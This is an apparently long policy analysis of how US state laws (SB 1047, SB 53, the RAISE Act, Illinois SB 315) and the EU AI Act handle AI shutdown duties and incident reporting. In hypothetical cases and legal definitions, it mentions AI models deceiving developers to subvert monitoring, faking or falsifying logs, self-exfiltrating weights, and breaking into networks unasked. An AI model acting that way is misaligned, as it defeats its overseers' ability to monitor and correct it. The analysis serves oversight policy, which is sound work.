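The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "a person" as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Taken literally, this wording would have required a developer to be able to stop its model on anyone's computer. The drafters may have meant only the developer's own machines, but they didn't write that, and the 16 April version did not change the wording.

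The committee text fixed most of this. It still listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, but an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was probably already outside the duty. The final text removed the remaining doubt by applying the control limit to the model as well.

Legislators narrowed which copies of a model the shutdown duty covered, but they extended the duty to more models. Under the February draft, a developer would have been exempt if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The June committee text removed this exemption, so every covered model would need a shutdown capability, even if its developer considered it harmless.

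They also removed a provision in the February draft that allowed a court to order the full shutdown of a model, or the deletion of its weights, when a developer broke the law. The final text referred only to injunctions and other appropriate relief, which might still have allowed a judge to order either one.

The reporting duty changed less. The February draft required developers to report incidents "in the most expedient time possible", and within 72 hours at most. The final text kept only the 72-hour limit, so a developer that understood a serious incident within an hour could have waited three days to report it. The February draft also sent reports to a new Frontier Model Division, which would have published them in anonymised form. Legislators dropped both the division and its duty to publish. Other developers would then have learned of an incident only if the Attorney General chose to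 tell them, which weakens one of the main reasons for a short deadline.

### Would the shutdown duty have ended open-weight release?

The early drafts gave companies that release their weights good reason to worry. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that supports open models, explained why in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. A developer no longer controls a copy of its model that someone else has downloaded, and the bill did not explain how anyone could shut that copy down. A developer that could not meet the shutdown requirement after releasing its weights would have to keep them private.

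Other opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop releasing models, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own with nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator and about 140 start-ups signed a letter criticising the "kill switch" for its effect on open-source AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", according to Fortune (2024).

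The AI Alliance acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, but it expected that open models could do so and that the law would then freeze open development at its 2024 level.

Wiener promised to change the bill, and did so in the June amendments. The analysis for the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself. It said the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The supporters' summary of the August text said the shutdown requirement does not apply to copies of released weights that other people use, because the developer does not control them.

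We think the amendment settled the objection to the shutdown duty, because a company could have released its weights and still complied in full by keeping a switch for its own service. Not every critic accepted this. In an August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that developers would have to add kill switches to their systems. After the amendment, that was true only of a developer's own service, not of the copies it gave away. Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

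The amendment did not resolve Lofgren's larger objection, which was that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what others did with them. The final text still barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That clause included derivatives the developer did not control. A company that has released its weights cannot add filters to the copies or block their users, as it could with a hosted model, so it would have had to rule out more of the risk before release.

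Supporters replied that ordinary negligence law already required reasonable care, and that the bill covered only harms that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled. That probably reduced the added legal risk, but only a court case could have shown by how much.

The reporting clause also covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer apparently would not have had to report incidents involving downloaded copies. Neither duty covered those copies, so the bill provided no further safeguard if the decision to release the model was wrong.

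### Were the requirements feasible and clear?

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". That is hard to accept for the shutdown of a hosted model, because the developer already controls whether the model answers each request, and the bill let the developer choose its own shutdown method.

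The complaint was stronger against the bill's early exemption. To qualify, a developer had to establish that its model was harmless before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The committee called the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption.

The committee added its own concern that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less computing power than the bill required to shift responsibility away from the original developer. Under the bill, that developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training threshold. Leaked figures, which the committee thought roughly right, put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI said its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which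 the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range, so it let a state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027. Legislators later softened the standard too, from "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. Developers could at least comply with the final text, because taking reasonable care doesn't require predicting every modification.

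Andreessen Horowitz made a different objection to the shutdown requirement in *Senate Bill 1047* on 2 August 2024. The firm argued that start-ups with products built on a covered model could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General had the model shut down. This overstated the Attorney General's power, since a court would have had to issue the order, but a shutdown would still have harmed those customers. Later that month, legislators removed the express power to order a full shutdown. The bill still didn't protect ordinary customers if the developer itself decided to shut down a model, because the duty to weigh disruption covered only critical infrastructure.

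The same letter called the bill as a whole "troublingly vague". The incident definition is an example of what the firm could have meant. The first kind of incident in the February draft was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model. The draft did not define "unsafe" or say how long a sequence had to be, so an agent that repeatedly gave bad investment advice might have qualified.

Legislators replaced both of those words with a requirement for a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm. This was a clear improvement because it tied the definition to a list of specific harms. But the definition now depended mostly on the word "demonstrably", and the bill did not say how large the increase had to be or how to measure it.

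Under SB 1047, a developer's duty to report the theft of a model's weights would have depended on how good its own tests were. If the tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the theft would clearly have been reportable. If they had found no such ability, the developer could have argued that the theft did not demonstrably increase the risk of any harm on the list. A company that had tested poorly would therefore have had less to report.

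The word "demonstrable" also fits awkwardly with the 72-hour deadline. The bill required a developer to report once it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, but an event counted as an incident only if the increase in risk was demonstrable. A cautious company would have reported on suspicion, while another might have waited until it could demonstrate the increase, and could have cited the text to justify waiting. The amendments therefore only partly answered the complaint about vagueness. Guidance with worked examples, like the European regulators' examples for data breaches, would probably have helped more than another change to the wording.

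### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It used cost and computing power, but Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. As a result, Newsom wrote, it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

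Newsom did not give either duty as a reason for his veto. In his veto message, he referred to the bill's requirements only as "certain safeguards and policies" and did not mention shutdown, incident reports or open-weight models. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's silence on the two duties in his veto message does not show that he approved of them. The message was short, and twelve days earlier he had expressed concern about a possible "chilling effect" on the industry, according to Pillsbury. His criticism about basic functions also bears on the shutdown duty, since a full shutdown stops a model's harmless uses along with its dangerous ones. It applies less to the reporting duty, which took effect only when the risk of a critical harm had increased. Still, the message gave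 legislators no reason to think that either duty was unacceptable in itself.

Newsom objected to a computing threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, he also announced that leading experts would help the state work on AI safeguards. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took up incident reporting again.

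## Reporting becomes law in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026

The experts who advised Newsom after the SB 1047 veto published their final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. They recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which AI companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders would check the results. One of the checks was adverse-event reporting, which governments use to learn about side effects of medicines and failures of equipment already in use.

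### The case for adverse-event reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued mainly from the gap between what developers and governments know. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette makers hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Reports from other industries give governments a record of complications, malfunctions and near misses. The experts argued that a similar record for AI would be a first step towards using data to weigh the benefits and costs of regulation. That partly met Newsom's demand for rules based on evidence.

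They recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be the first to see the model fail, and the developer may never hear about it.

This argument doesn't require a very short deadline, because a record of incidents is about as useful if reports arrive after 15 days as after three. Speed matters when an authority has to respond to an emergency, and California's legislators eventually wrote a separate rule for that.

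### The shutdown duty shrinks, then disappears

Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used SB 53 to put the experts' recommendations into law. The July 2025 draft had a reporting duty but nothing on shutdown. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), Wiener agreed to add a weak version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. A large developer would have had to state in its published safety protocol whether it could carry out a full shutdown in a critical incident, but it could have answered no and still complied.

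Like SB 1047's final text, the amendment applied only to models that the developer still controlled. The disclosure would have taken almost no effort for a hosted model. Customers and officials would have learned which companies claimed to have a switch, but not whether it worked.

The text of 5 September dropped even this, leaving no shutdown clause. The final act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September, has none either. The closest thing left is a requirement that large developers publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company may include a shutdown procedure there, but it doesn't have to.

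If a large developer's framework includes a shutdown procedure, that procedure becomes binding, because the act penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. That gives a company's lawyers some reason to keep the procedure vague or leave it out. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

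The act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events.

| Event in SB 53 | Must harm have occurred? | Are evaluations excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, but damage to property can be enough | No |
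| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| A model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | No, but the manner must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Yes, if someone designed the evaluation to elicit the behaviour |

Under the first definition, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A thief might need months to do anything harmful with the weights, and the developer would then have to find out that the harm came from its stolen model. By then, a report would be of little use to anyone trying to recover the weights or warn likely targets.

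The second depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property damage above $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
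- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property. On the natural reading, this kind of incident has occurred only once the harm passes one of the two thresholds. An attack by an AI agent that cost a bank $300 million but hurt nobody would therefore probably not qualify.

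The act does not define "loss of control" in the third event. If an agent ignores a stop command for ten minutes and then obeys, a developer and an official could disagree about whether that was a loss of control. The disagreement is less important because the event also requires death or injury, so most such episodes would not have to be reported either way.

Only the fourth event covers near misses. It applies only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer, and the deception is aimed at controls or monitoring. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which raises the same difficulty as the word "demonstrably" in SB 1047.

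The exclusion for evaluations is reasonable, because developers deliberately provoke deception in tests and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. It is also fairly narrow. If a model disabled the monitoring software during a programming test and faked a log to hide this, the exclusion would not apply, because nobody designed the test to elicit deception.

### What the definition lost on the way

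The July draft was much broader. It counted any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also counted loss of control that damaged property, and deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. A later analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

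New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. As passed in June 2025, it required reports of a "safety incident". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant a known case of critical harm, or any of several listed events that demonstrably increased the risk of it. The list resembled SB 1047's and included theft of the model weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. New York later amended the act to replace its definition of a safety incident with California's four events.

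Three hypothetical cases show how much the changes matter.

| Case | SB 53, July 2025 draft | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Both laws as they now stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody has been hurt | Reportable | Reportable if the theft gives evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| An agent breaks into a supplier's network without being asked and causes $20 million in damage | Reportable if this is a loss of control | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
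| A model doing ordinary work inside the company falsifies its logs to escape monitoring | Reportable | Reportable if it gives evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Opponents of the broader definitions had a point, because the July draft had no test of seriousness and would have made a contractor's brief, harmless look at a weights file reportable. But legislators could have excluded such cases by requiring increased risk, as New York's first version did. They required injury instead, which excluded both the AI-agent break-ins of summer 2026 and the near misses that the California experts had wanted governments to learn from.

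SB 53's whistleblower chapter keeps a slightly wider definition of an incident. There, theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the models do not have to be above the computing threshold. The wider definition affects which employees the act protects, since it covers staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not add to what the company must report.

### California's two deadlines

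A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

Legislators added the 24-hour rule in July 2025, after comparing their bill with New York's. The committee asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General, then the designated recipient of the reports, was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. It gave the example of a developer that detects its model helping someone develop a bioweapon. The committee kept the 15-day deadline for ordinary reports and directed urgent reports to people who could act on them.

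This was a sensible division, but the September amendments undermined it. The 24-hour rule applies to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk. Under the July text, a theft of weights was an incident as soon as it happened, so the rule would have covered a theft that was about to lead to deaths. Under the final definition, the same theft becomes an incident only once someone has been hurt. Read literally, the rule now covers danger that continues after a first injury or comes from a model that has deceived its developer, but not most threats that have not yet caused harm. The committee's own bioweapon example might not qualify. A developer in that position would presumably call the police anyway, but the act would not clearly require it.

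### Who receives the reports in California

Under the final act, developers send ordinary reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The form covers the same four basic facts as New York's. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the act follows the experts' advice to combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

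Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Legislators said a report might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption fixes a weakness of SB 1047, which did not protect incident reports from disclosure.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The act provides no route for warning other developers. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary would help researchers and legislators but would usually arrive too late for a company whose model has the same weakness as one already reported.

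Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They could reveal some problems that the incident definition leaves out, but they cover only what the company chose to assess.

The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company that just exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

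### New York keeps the 72 hours and little else

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, gave large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The deadline had the same two triggers as the one in SB 1047. Reports would have gone to the state's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Willkie (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to substitute California's wording for much of the bill but keep several of its original provisions. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the Legislature will pass agreed changes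 in its next session. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul's first signature (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Matching California's text probably made New York's law easier to defend against the complaint that each state was inventing its own rules.

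| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A known critical harm, or a listed event with demonstrable evidence of increased risk | The four critical safety incidents in California's act |
| Clock trigger | Learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts supporting a reasonable belief |
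| Window | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change to what starts the 72-hour clock probably matters least, because "reasonable belief" still starts it and will usually come before a determination. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* includes reasonable belief in its description of the duty, although Axios mentions only the determination.

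The new definition matters much more. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, the clearest difference between its bill and California's, but a short deadline for reporting the theft of weights has no effect if the theft is no longer reportable. The two laws now cover the same few events, so it would be misleading to call New York's five times as strict because its deadline is one-fifth as long. New York also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

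One way New York went further than California was by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge developers fees to fund its work. The office will also publish an annual report on AI safety. Its rules could in principle explain what "loss of control" means, or when deception shows increased risk. Cal OES has no comparable general power to make rules. The only regulations SB 53 expressly lets it adopt concern federal equivalents, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators change some of the definitions. New York's department also has years of experience with the 72-hour rule for financial companies, including the argument over when the 72 hours should start.

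Much of the remaining text comes from California's law, apparently including the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the option of complying through an equivalent federal law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The new office and the Attorney General enforce the act, and IRMI notes that private individuals cannot sue under it. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

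### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act repeats California's four reportable incidents almost word for word. It takes its 72-hour window from New York, but with a single trigger: the clock starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This is the clearest of the three states' triggers, because a company can't point to a pending determination or argue about what "discover" means.

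The report goes to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. As in the other two states, the report is short and the developer may amend it later. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, so it has the same gap. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The first annual summary is due by 1 January 2029.

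According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties begin in 2028. The reporting section has no later start date, so the 72-hour duty should apply from the first day. From that date, large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming a first, second and third contact person, so officials will know whom to call in an emergency.

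Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. California's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the proposal.

The audit may be of limited help with incident reporting, because it covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor could check whether the company follows its own published procedure for identifying incidents, but the act does not expressly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. Illinois also does not require a shutdown capability, so an auditor would examine a shutdown procedure only if the company had put one in its framework.

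The earlier version of the Illinois bill, which the Senate passed, set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties applied only to large developers.

### The three laws side by side

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
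| Reportable events | Four critical safety incidents | The same four | The same four |
| Clock trigger | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Window | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Apparently the same | The same |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
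| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (Senate text) |
| Federal equivalent | Cal OES may designate one | Apparently similar | The agency must designate one, and it must require audits |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Not required | Not required | Not required |

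Because all three laws define a reportable event the same way, a developer covered by all of them will have to decide only once whether an event is reportable. It can write one short report and send it to every authority. From January 2027, the practical deadline will be 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and California's 15-day deadline will matter mainly to a company that chooses to tell California last. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the differences between the two laws may still affect companies trying to comply. For incident reporting, those differences seem manageable.

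The shared wording also means that if the definition leaves out an important kind of incident, a developer does not have to report it in any of the three states. More states could copy the definition, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks.

The provisions on federal equivalents are meant to spare companies from reporting the same incident to several governments. In California, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard and does so, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting section. A breach of the federal standard counts as a breach of state law.

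The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California. The state could therefore lose its direct source of information and have to rely on a federal agency to pass on what it learned. Illinois sets stricter conditions, under which a federal rule must require audits of both catastrophic risk and incident reporting. That is more than Illinois expressly requires of its own auditors. Congress had not enacted a frontier AI reporting law by early December 2026, so this route remained mostly theoretical.

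### California's first year

Of the three states, only California has had the duty in force for any length of time. Cal OES's cybersecurity centre runs an online portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers also use it to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments.

There appears to be no public count of the incident reports that Cal OES has received. The first annual summary is not due until January 2027. It may not reveal much, because Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and the law covers so few companies that even an anonymised description could identify the developer.

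A low number would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report some, or that the events people worry about did not meet the definition. To tell these apart, Cal OES would need to know about incidents that fell just short of the threshold, which developers have no duty to report. It could learn of some from the risk summaries and reports from the public.

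The most substantial outside study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer. They observe that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They regard the law as a critical first step, but list incident reporting among the areas where California has more to do. They want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and also raise the question of how officials should sort and prioritise it.

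Several of the writers have a stake in the law's approach. Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another writer has since joined Cal OES. Because they had reasons to present the law as a success, their concern about missing information carries more weight than their support for its basic design.

A California plan from the same month would shorten the 15-day window to 48 hours. The shorter window alone would bring Cal OES the same reports sooner, but would not make the theft of a model's weights reportable before someone gets hurt.

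## The European Union's staged deadlines for AI incidents

A developer that follows the EU's code of practice for advanced models must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. It would not have to report such a theft in California, New York or Illinois. The code supports the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which came into force in August 2024 and contains two separate reporting duties.

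### The two reporting tracks

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which also polices the safety of ordinary products, in the country where the incident happened.

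Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 requires them to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

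A company can fall under both articles, for example if it sells a recruitment tool built on its own model. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, most such companies send their high-risk reports to the AI Office too.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

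- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are far lower than the American ones. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a condition that puts one person in hospital can be serious harm to health. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it as intended, and the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. In California, damage to property alone must exceed $1 billion.

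The draft sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights. It would require a report only when a breach significantly interferes with rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action from them.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticised them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold for a serious incident is difficult to apply uniformly. The draft guidance gives useful examples but covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it refers developers to the code of practice and other Commission guidelines.

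The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where "GPAI" means general-purpose AI, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that the Act's definition lacks. These breaches include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, in which an outsider or the model itself gains access to the weights in secure storage or transfers them out.

Developers probably have to report a theft that causes no further harm, because otherwise the Code's express mention of exfiltration would have almost no effect. However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict, so a developer could argue that such a theft is not a serious incident under the Act and need not be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions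 the Code leaves unanswered.

Near misses mostly fall outside both tracks. The Code calls for near-miss data only where it may be connected to an incident that happened.

### How close the link to the harm must be

The draft guidance on high-risk systems applies a but-for test. A malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the malfunction, or probably would not have. The word "indirectly" covers harm that comes about through someone else's decision. For example, if a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the provider must report the resulting injury.

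The draft limits this to cases where people used the system as intended or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors.

Both tracks can require a company to report without proof of a causal link. Under Article 73, the duty arises once the provider has established a reasonable likelihood of a link. The Code covers a link that the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

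The two deadlines run from different points, though. Article 73's outer limit runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident, so a long inquiry into the cause does not extend it. The Code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This is reasonable because a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate every accident in the news, but it also favours a company that doesn't look very hard. To counter this, the Code calls for developers to review police reports, media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell outsiders how to report problems.

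### The deadlines and the reports

| Kind of harm | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

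These deadlines are all maximums. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a likely link between its AI system and the incident. The two-day limit applies to serious incidents that are also "widespread infringements", which harm people's collective interests across several countries. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

The two-day limit in Article 73 may apply less often than it appears to. Where another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider of certain high-risk systems, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches. The draft guidance applies this exception to AI that helps run electricity, gas, water and road traffic. Operators in those sectors would report an outage under NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours. The AI Act would require another report only if, for example,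 the system had cut power mainly to poor districts.

For a general-purpose model, the Code asks for reports in stages.

| Report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Dates, harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and what it recommends that authorities do |
| Interim | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | Updates, and whatever the developer has learned about the root cause and related patterns |
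| Final | Within 60 days of resolution | All of the above, with a full analysis of the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed |

The first report requires much more information than the short American forms. A developer is unlikely to know the whole chain of events after two days, but it can write that it does not know yet. Asking the developer what authorities should do is a good idea, because the developer may be the first to see that other companies need a warning.

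An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. The developer initially judges whether it has done this, so it has some control over when the interim reports stop. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The firm act legal would expect the form to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, interim or final. It also notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but wonders whether that will hold in practice.

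Reports on high-risk systems are simpler. The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, with no fixed deadline. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives overwriting log files as an example. Switching a system off does not necessarily break this rule if the provider keeps an intact copy and the logs, but a hurried software update might.

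### A stolen model and a hospital

In this invented case, thieves steal a model's weights in 2027 from a developer that has signed the Code, and later use the model to attack a hospital.

| Date | Event | Developer's first report due |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | The developer discovers that thieves copied the weights | Monday 8 March (5 days) |
| Monday 12 April | Ransomware disables a hospital's patient records | None yet, because the developer does not know of any link |
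| Wednesday 21 April | Police tell the developer that the attackers wrote the ransomware with the stolen model | Friday 23 April (2 days) if the records are beyond recovery, otherwise Monday 26 April (5 days) |
| Tuesday 27 April | Police connect a patient's death to the outage | Friday 7 May (10 days) |

The developer would also have to file interim reports on the theft by 5 April and 3 May. The Code lets a developer combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period. A theft and a hospital outage are probably not similar, so a cautious developer would file a new first report on 23 April.

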